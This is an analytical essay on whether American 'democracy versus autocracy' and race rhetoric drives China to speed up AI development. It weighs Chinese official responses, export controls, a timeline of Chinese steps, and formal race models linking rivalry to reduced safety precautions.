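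Other specialists think this approach ignores the source of the rivalry. The Alliance for Securing Democracy promoted an article arguing that removing ideology from American foreign policy would be "ahistorical and unstrategic". Describing a rival's aims accurately can be worth the offence it causes, particularly if it helps allies prepare.

### What Beijing says it hears

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the CEO of the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, which drew a series of Chinese responses that month. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that he warned of "grave danger for the United States and the world" if China took the lead. He wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wrote that slowing AI globally would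 require China's cooperation.

Two days later a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, about the essay. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, and that all parties should develop AI together for the good of humanity. *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, the version in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that he warned against "threat narratives", which is closer to a complaint about framing. He does not mention democracy in either version.

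China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that weekend in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Chen wrote that adversaries could use AI to threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security". He was most concerned about "hostile forces" using fabricated text, images and social media accounts to wage "cognitive warfare". According to the translator David Cowhig (2026), the ministry fears that AI could cheaply produce networks of false but convincing voices, which would endanger the CCP's hold on power and the socialist system.

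Chen had ordinary security worries too. He expected countries with an advantage in AI to impose technology controls in the name of national security and to monopolize industry standards. Maria Dima's *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (2026), a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that he called two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, new threats to Chinese cybersecurity. He also said that the American military's use of AI in the war between Israel and Iran had shown a fundamental change in how countries fight. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, interpreted the warnings as part of a broader view that Beijing must move faster in using AI to find vulnerabilities and defend itself. If Chan is right, Chen's article is a small example of fear leading to acceleration.

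The article is still weak evidence that American language caused the fear. Chen did not mention the calls for a slowdown, and Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Business Times, saw no sign that the timing was coordinated. A Chinese security official could worry about American hacking tools and foreign propaganda even if every American executive spoke only of market share. The article does support Haas's point that threats to a political system can weigh as heavily as military ones. Chen's fears about AI propaganda also closely match Amodei's hope that AI will weaken censorship.

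State media objected more directly. A Global Times editorial, quoted by The Korea Times, described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Also in the Global Times, Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, singled out his condition that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead. To Beijing, that looks like a proposal to keep China permanently in second place. Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University, told the newspaper that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages, and complained that Washington's winner-takes-all thinking was pushing safety aside.

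Xin was responding to American politicians as well as to Amodei. The article began with Donald Trump's remark that whoever wins AI "wins" and a warning from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, about losing America's edge to China. Neither man, as quoted, appealed to democracy. The Chinese complaints are mostly about containment, technology controls and the race itself, so they give little reason to think that Beijing would find a national race framing much less offensive than a democratic one.

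### How much public statements can prove

Guo's job is to promote China's position to the foreign press. A government that wanted American chips would describe export controls as hostile whether it was frightened or merely inconvenienced. The Global Times chooses which experts to quote, so their comments show what message the state is willing to project more than what its leaders privately believe. One of them, the technology analyst Ma Jihua, did not sound afraid in saying that the United States would not constrain China's progress.

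Chen Yixin's article deserves somewhat more weight because he wrote it for an official Chinese magazine about what China itself should do. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system of risk controls set up quickly. But his security ministry, like an American defence contractor, gains money and authority when others take threats seriously.

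Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, warned that even a state's behaviour rarely shows whether it is driven by hope of gain or fear of loss, since either can lead to the same hostile act. Historians therefore need private records, but those can point either way. In a secret meeting in 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called earlier Soviet policy stupid because it had driven Turkey and Iran to side with the Americans and British, which supports the idea that threats create enemies. But in 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov had privately told an American reporter that Moscow would meet Western concessions with further demands. No comparable records of Chinese decisions about AI are public.

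### The case for firmness

Litvinov's warning is what the deterrence model would predict. Jervis contrasted this model with the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *17.40F17 American Foreign Policy Lecture Slides* (2017), compares the two. In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, believing that this will improve its behaviour. The target becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, the first state concludes that it was too mild, and a minor dispute grows into a confrontation. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions in the same hope. The other side infers that threats work and demands more. When the first state then stands firm, its rival no longer believes it and may go too far.

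Historical cases support both. Jervis thinks Britain's leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the danger of needless conflict that they treated Hitler as a ruler with limited grievances, and their policy helped to destroy Europe. In 1950, Western leaders took North Korea's invasion of the South to mean that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Later evidence suggests that he approved it only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. If so, a clearer American commitment might have prevented the war.

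Applied to AI, the deterrence model suggests that blunt talk about autocracy could make the world safer. If Chinese leaders believe that democracies are united and will not give up their lead, they may decide that a race is hopeless. Softer language could persuade them that American resolve is fading and encourage them to test export controls or steal more research.

The handout lists conditions that favour each approach, and China's case is mixed. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, because it is more likely to think its threats produced them. They are also riskier when they add to the recipient's power. Both points support caution about selling advanced chips, since China can use chips it buys this year to train the systems it uses to bargain next year. But conciliation may be safer with a state that does not consider itself an aggressor, and Chinese officials consistently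 present their country as the one under pressure.

The condition about power suggests treating language and chips separately. If American officials stopped describing AI as a struggle against autocracy, China would gain no computing power. The change could still look like weakness, but it would be much easier to reverse than a shipment of chips. A government can therefore accept the deterrence model for hardware without accepting it for speeches. It can keep its export controls and improve its security against spies while speaking less threateningly.

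### Evidence that would tell the models apart

In a passage quoted by the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes, Jervis advised people debating policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary would count as evidence. It helps to answer before the adversary acts, because afterwards both camps can claim, like Merton's prophet, that events proved them right.

The most useful test would change the language and hold everything else steady. Suppose American officials stopped talking about defeating autocracy for a year but left chip controls and military spending alone. If the spiral model is right, China would respond with some restraint, perhaps by sharing information about a dangerous model or accepting an inspection. If the deterrence model is right, China would treat the change as a retreat and press for looser chip controls. Repeated small exchanges would reveal more than one large gesture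 and do less damage if they failed. Jervis also recommends breaking large bargains into small steps, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before it risks anything more.

Private records would be better evidence still. If the spiral model fits, internal Chinese documents should show leaders who regret the race and look for ways out, but hold back mainly because they fear Washington would exploit their restraint. Leaders should also cite American threats as a reason for speeding up, and ideological threats in particular if the democracy-versus-autocracy framing matters. If the deterrence model fits, the documents should show leaders looking for openings, counting American concessions as victories and retreating when they met resistance.

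Even then, the answer could depend on how far back one traces a motive. Recent scholarship suggests that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to increase pressure on the American position in West Berlin, which looks aggressive. But Jervis argues that Khrushchev cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to shore up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which looks defensive. A Chinese plan to overtake the United States in AI could likewise have an aggressive-looking aim with a defensive-looking motive behind it.

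Conciliation could also fail for a reason that neither model captures well. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but neither side can offer anything that would make the other feel safe. In one version, the mere existence of a different social system is the threat. If the United States and China are in that position, gentler language would help little, and its failure would not prove that China had been an aggressor all along.

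## Whether China is racing, and whether American words are a cause

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Whether race talk is a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on what China was doing when Americans began to say that it was racing to superintelligence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argues that China was not racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which appeared as a book chapter in 2026, he concludes that the narrative of a US–China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

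He calls it plausible that AI will one day let the leader keep its lead indefinitely, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). But he points out that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and the only race to AGI he sees is among companies, most of them American.

*China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, reports that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close and consider today's methods a promising step that probably won't be enough. It also reports that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that there are no signs of a huge state programme to build it. The government has concentrated on spreading existing AI through the economy,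 because it wants growth that depends less on cheap exports. For example, it has adopted policies to give small firms as well as large ones more data and computing power.

Transformer found similar priorities in Chinese documents. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for putting AI to work across industries, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests it sees AI more as a tool for every industry than as a weapon that decides who rules. The comparison doesn't rule out military ambitions, though, because steam-powered gunboats helped Britain defeat China in the First Opium War.

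Physical evidence is more useful than published plans, because a government can keep a secret programme out of its plans much more easily than it can hide the chips and power stations the programme requires. A state-led effort to build AGI by American methods would need enormous computing power concentrated in a few projects. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize computing power.

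In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also point to Chinese work on safety. In February 2025, leading Chinese AI scientists and policy specialists launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. That summer, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance. These steps suggest that China wants to manage the risks, but they are weak evidence about how fast it is developing AI, because the United States also had a government AI safety institute while its companies raced one another.

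### Leadership, general AI and a sprint to superintelligence

People who disagree about whether China is racing often have different ambitions in mind. A government can want to lead in AI for exports, modern weapons and prestige. A laboratory can aim for AGI without a deadline or much help from the state. A government racing to build superintelligence first would probably pool scarce chips, impose secrecy and accept serious danger.

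China wants to lead in AI. In July 2017 its State Council, the country's cabinet, published the *New Generation AI Development Plan*, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council called AI a new focus of international competition. It also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their advances, and listed command decisions, war games and defence equipment among AI's military uses. An army can want all of these without believing in superintelligence, since a drone that recognizes tanks is useful even if AI never surpasses human generals.

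Amadori and colleagues report that the government has since announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in AI and robotics. The announcement they cite came from Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, so much of the money may be ordinary business finance. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) credits China with over 70% of the world's AI patent filings and with the most research papers, though American work dominates the most cited ones.

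Some Chinese companies also want AGI. Transformer names the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, but adds that they invest a fraction of what Western laboratories do. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. That comparison understates Chinese investment, because Zhipu is much smaller than Alibaba, which in February 2025 promised at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. American companies still spend far more, but Alibaba is spending enough that its chief executive should be taken seriously when he calls AGI the company's primary objective.

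It isn't always clear what Chinese speakers mean by AGI. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will produce AGI. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A Chinese lab that announces AGI as its goal may therefore be working on a robot that can learn any factory job, while an American reader imagines a system that designs its own successor.

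China's top leaders have mentioned general AI too. In April 2023 the Politburo, the CCP's senior leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing it and to guard against the risks. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer describes this wording as cautious, with no commitment to any particular approach. Neither statement makes general AI a national target.

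Chinese models are also closer to the frontier than the word "fiction" might suggest. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves say that Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 matched leading Western models when they appeared in 2024. By 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI led in openly released models. Chinese developers still led that category in 2026, though the strongest American models remained ahead overall.

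Some of this performance comes from copying. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could then train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic wants stricter limits on China, so it has an interest in publicizing such cases. If the claim is right, the companies were trying hard to keep up, though learning from a rival's answers is closer to following than to leading.

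There is much less evidence of a sprint. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. There are small signs of both, such as reports that Chinese authorities have warned the country's AI leaders against travelling to the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing in other respects, including efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

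Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore has good support for his narrow claim that China's government has not joined a race to superintelligence. China is still competing at the frontier, and he and Loke accept that competition will continue. The evidence doesn't establish why Beijing has held back. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on scale. Until China gets more chips, it will be hard to tell whether it is unable to race or doesn't want to.

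### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). It asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies its highest priority rating. With that rating, a company building a data centre could get scarce equipment ahead of most other customers.

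The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that same month, in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, that the commission had only weak evidence that China was racing to AGI. A crash programme to beat China makes little sense if China isn't racing. Later findings fit his objection, since neither Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in 2025 nor Transformer in 2026 could identify a Chinese programme of the kind that the commission wanted the United States to outrun.

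The commission's supporters could answer that waiting for proof would be reckless, because large projects take years and China had already declared that it wanted to lead the world in AI. This is a reasonable argument for better intelligence, tighter laboratory security and more research, but a weaker argument for announcing a race, since the announcement might provoke one.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for the commission. Scientists urged the American government to build an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first, a sensible fear given what they knew at the time. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued anyway. An AGI project with its own budget, contractors and staff could just as easily continue after the government learned that China had never been close.

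A proposal like this can also attract support from people who don't believe in its goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects some officials to pursue superintelligence and a lasting advantage over every other country. He expects others to consider that a fantasy, yet support some of the same measures because they see AI as an important but normal technology. He thinks this disagreement is dangerous, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers within each country had held vastly different views of what the bombs could do. A Chinese analyst who saw Congress fund data centres would have trouble telling which group was in charge.

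### The export controls of October 2022

American words were not the only thing that could have alarmed China. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that restricted China's access to the hardware behind advanced AI. They had four main parts:

- Companies needed a licence to sell China chips above certain limits on calculating speed and on how fast the chips exchange data. The limits covered Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI.
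- They also needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips.
- American citizens and residents needed permission to help such factories, even if they already worked there.
- The rules reached many chips made abroad with American technology. For example, a Taiwanese factory could no longer freely make a powerful AI chip for the Chinese company that had designed it.

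Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for the Chinese market, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover them. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked and then reopened sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China. It later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200.

The Commerce Department justified the original controls by citing China's military modernization and human rights abuses. Officials' beliefs about AGI probably mattered too. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, Jason Matheny was one of the people behind the controls. He had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford and served on the NSCAI.

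Ideology may have influenced the decision to target China. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy discussions in 2021 and 2022 first dealt with the misuse of advanced AI in general, then narrowed to China as an "authoritarian" actor that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Policymakers supported American developers while trying to slow China down, and the October 2022 export controls were the first major result.

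The controls gave China a practical reason to build its own supply of chips. Chris McGuire, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, describes two separate production systems, with most American chips made in Taiwan and Chinese companies now designing and making their AI chips in China. By May 2025 Huawei was offering the Ascend 910C chip and CloudMatrix 384, a large system built from such chips. UTS rated the chip as comparable to the best American ones. McGuire is more doubtful, because total computing power is what counts. A country can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, up to a point, but it still has to manufacture them all.

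Phenomenal World considers American chip restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, potentially even in the Taiwan Strait. In both accounts, China is reacting to the loss of chips, which would harm it just as much if American officials had never mentioned autocracy.

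China wanted to make its own chips long before the United States imposed export controls on them in 2022. It created a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the following year. In 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, which showed every other large Chinese technology company that its supplies could be restricted too. The 2022 controls can therefore explain why China pursued its goal more urgently, but they did not create that goal.

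The export controls may also have sped up China's chipmakers while slowing its AI laboratories. IT Brief New Zealand reports on a debate at Johns Hopkins University in which Lindsay Gorman, who supports the controls, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Gorman took this as evidence that the controls work, since DeepSeek also complained of needing twice the power to get the same results. Whether the controls made China race may therefore have a different answer for chipmakers than for laboratories.

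### What came before each Chinese step

If American words caused China to speed up, Chinese steps should come after them, and Chinese documents should sometimes mention them. The table lists nine Chinese steps since 2017, the American or commercial events that preceded them, and the reasons Chinese sources gave.

| Date | Chinese step | What came before | Reason in the Chinese source |
|---|---|---|---|
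| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan to lead in AI by 2030 | Other countries publish AI strategies | International competition in general |
| December 2022 | China files a complaint at the World Trade Organization | The October 2022 controls | The export controls |
| April 2023 | The Politburo tells officials to attach importance to general AI | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Neither American rhetoric nor the controls |
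| July 2024 | The CCP adopts a resolution on reform and modernization | The United States tightens its controls in 2023 | Economic goals and technological "chokepoints" |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model | OpenAI releases o1, a similar model | Neither, though DeepSeek complains of chip bans |
| July–August 2025 | Regulators summon Nvidia over its chips | Washington reopens sales of the H20 | The security of American chips |
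| August 2025 | The State Council publishes details of the AI+ Initiative | The White House publishes "Winning the Race" | Growth and the spread of AI through industry |
| March 2026 | The government publishes its Five-Year Plan | Washington allows some sales of the H200 | Neither, in the passage on general AI |
| September 2026 | The minister of state security calls for stronger risk controls | American developers release models with advanced hacking skills | Technology controls, American models and hostile propaganda |

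American fears of losing an AI race took hold after China released its 2017 AI plan, so American race talk can hardly have caused the plan. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper on the dangers of race rhetoric is dated November 2017, four months after the plan, when the rhetoric was still too new to have had much effect on Chinese policy.

After 2022, China cited the export controls more often than American speeches as a reason for its actions. Its complaint at the World Trade Organization named the controls, and the 2024 resolution referred to them indirectly through "chokepoints", the usual Chinese term for technologies that foreigners can cut off. China gave domestic reasons, or none, for most of the steps that concern AI itself. Chinese officials and state newspapers did attack American "threat narratives" in September 2026, but they did not give that language as their reason for a new programme.

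DeepSeek's R1 probably owed more to OpenAI's o1 than to any speech or regulation. Arbel and Tokson explain that researchers had long suspected a model would do better if it used more computing power to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the idea worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Any American laboratory that released such a model would have given its Chinese competitors the same clue, even if it had never mentioned China.

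R1 also shows that Chinese AI development can influence American rhetoric. DeepSeek, which was reacting to an American product, released the model on the day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, then cited R1 as evidence of a race and as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

The Nvidia episode complicates the claim that export controls are the main cause of China's push to make its own chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese regulators called Nvidia in to explain suspected security weaknesses, which the company denied. China should have welcomed the H20's return if it had wanted its own chips only because Washington withheld American ones. UTS (2025) expected China to ban Nvidia's chips from government and defence purchasing and to push harder for self-sufficiency. Perhaps Beijing had learned from the controls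 that Washington could cut off supplies again at any time, or perhaps Chinese officials had wanted independence all along and used the security concern as a pretext. Both explanations fit, and under either one, looser controls would not quickly undo China's effort.

The commission, an official American body, publicly called for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Well over a year later, Transformer could find no matching Chinese effort. This is close to a natural experiment on whether American words cause China to race, and it counts against the idea that provocative language does so quickly. It doesn't rule out a slower effect, and Beijing may have discounted the proposal because it came from an advisory body that could not fund it.

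American words reach China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that discussions of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* had nearly 280,000 views on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Of the 61 Chinese sources in the study, 85% presented Western texts without taking a position on them. But the study describes a "systematic scrubbing of China" in Chinese coverage. Readers who see only the scrubbed versions may learn about the danger of losing control of AI but miss the passages about defeating their government, though officials can read the originals.

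The best direct evidence that American words affect China is an anecdote. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that is typical, American language affects China more by weakening the people who would slow existing programmes than by starting new ones, and such an effect would rarely show up in a government plan. But this is one person's remark, and the line framed AI as a national race and did not mention democracy.

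The sequence has other limits. Official Chinese documents seldom explain what prompted them, and a phrase such as "technological self-reliance" could be a response to a speech, a regulation or both. American words and actions also tend to come close together. Three weeks before the October 2022 controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A Chinese official who decided that October to spend more on chip factories would have had both the speech and the controls in mind, and the dates could not show how much each one mattered.

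American words may also have influenced China indirectly, by shaping American policy. If The Cairo Review's account is right, describing China as an authoritarian threat helped bring about the export controls, which then made China's drive for its own chips more urgent. This explanation fits the Chinese documents better than the idea that Beijing was reacting to speeches. It is weaker as an account of why Washington imposed the controls, because the Commerce Department's military reasons would have applied to any powerful rival. Officials might have imposed much the same controls without calling the contest one between democracy and autocracy.

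## A model of how hostility lowers safety

American rhetoric may have more effect on how carefully laboratories work than on whether new Chinese programmes start. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which hostility between developers makes them less careful. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on it.

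### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

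A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory, as would someone who meant "Better dead than Red" literally.

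### Deriving the leader's safety

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. The leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, so its own safety has to be just below *s* − Δ.
2. If the follower overtakes, its AI is safe with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff is also about *s* − Δ.
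3. If it stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.
5. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. It chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

The leader's safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, explaining only that at this point the follower's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later derived it as a limiting case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

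| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The ratio between the two percentages is useful, but the percentages themselves are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a lead or enmity on these scales.

### How a policy can cancel itself

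Critics of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing want to lower enmity (*e*), and its defenders want to raise the lead (Δ). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. Doubling the lead or halving enmity would raise it to 0.8, but if the lead and enmity both double, safety stays at 0.4. Until the leader reaches full safety, a policy raises safety only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

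Amodei's entente strategy could undermine itself in this way. It would deny China chips to widen the democracies' lead, but isolating China and getting information past its censors could make its leaders more hostile.

Defenders of the framing can reply that enmity has a maximum of 1 in the model. If Chinese leaders already think an American victory would be as bad as losing control of AI, enmity is at that maximum, so harsher language can't lower safety any further, and every increase in the lead is a gain.

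The effect also depends on whose enmity rises. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The leader expects to win, so its opinion of the follower doesn't affect its choice of safety level. If the United States is ahead and both sides know it, American hostility towards China would make American laboratories less careful only if it first made Chinese leaders more hostile. There is little evidence that American language does this.

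The leader's own enmity affects its safety once the leader thinks it could lose, either through bad luck or because it isn't sure who is ahead. So does its belief about the size of its lead. With enmity at 0.5, a laboratory with a lead of 0.2 will needlessly cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2 if it is told that its lead is only 0.1. Exaggerating how close China is could therefore do as much damage as exaggerating how bad a Chinese victory would be.

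For many American laboratories, the nearest rival is another American company. If the derivation is extended to rivals with different levels of enmity, an American company 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.2 limits the leader's safety to 0.5, as does a Chinese laboratory 0.4 behind with enmity of 0.8. Better relations with China would make the leader safer only if a Chinese laboratory were the one limiting its safety.

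### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, but their detailed results are more mixed. They compare three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows every team's. The first case is always at least as safe as the other two, but which of those two is safer varies.

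The order depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities can vary. When they vary widely, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas for two teams give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races.

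Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so the team with the best score will probably win but might not. They find that openness is safer than secrecy unless a small lead in performance almost guarantees a win. One of their examples is the race to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its production but kept its real capabilities secret, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

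Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public or when nobody knows them. If capabilities are public and range from 0 to 1, and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If each team knows only its own capability, and capabilities vary widely enough, extra teams can reduce the danger because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

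Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. This is a point in favour of a coalition of democracies, provided its companies stop racing one another.

### Where enmity comes from

In the 2013 model, enmity is a number that the modellers choose. Emery-Xu and colleagues identify two sources for it. One is existing rivalry. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. The other is how much losing the race would harm the loser. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to accept much danger to finish a new fighter jet first, because coming second would do them little harm.

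The democracy-versus-autocracy framing could strengthen both sources of enmity. It presents the other side as an enemy of freedom, and it often comes with the claim that the winner will dominate everyone else. But a national race framing can come with that claim too.

The model therefore supports the critics only if they can show separately that the framing raises enmity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. If they are right, enmity may partly depend on policy, but the model does not describe how speeches or agreements would change it.

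Emery-Xu and colleagues also give defenders of the framing some support. They suggest that democracies may be more anxious than autocracies to avoid a disaster, since democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. Under this assumption, autocracies in their model cut more corners, and a democracy cuts more corners against an autocracy than against another democracy. The difference between political systems would then affect safety even if nobody talked about it. They don't test whether China would accept more risk from AI than the United States. If it would, a race against China would be more dangerous for everyone, and that is as good a reason to avoid the race as to try to win it.

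### When a larger lead is more dangerous

In the 2013 model, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, reaches a different result by modeling the race over many periods. Each state gradually learns more about the technology. In every period, it can wait, deploy its most powerful version, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states.

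As in the older model, higher enmity never reduces the danger. The effect of a lead depends on how the trailing state responds. If it has almost no chance of winning, it gives up. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable system more safely. Danger arises when a hostile state is behind but has a reasonable chance of winning if it deploys a system it barely understands. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

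This complicates the defenders' advice to raise Δ. Export controls that put Chinese laboratories slightly further behind could make a cautious competitor desperate, while controls that put them far behind could persuade them to stop. The same policy could increase the danger for several years before reducing it.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that trailing makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The player with the most progress won a prize but might suffer a setback. Falling behind drove players toward unsafe development. However, the setback affected only the player who suffered it, whereas a reckless AI developer would also endanger its opponent.

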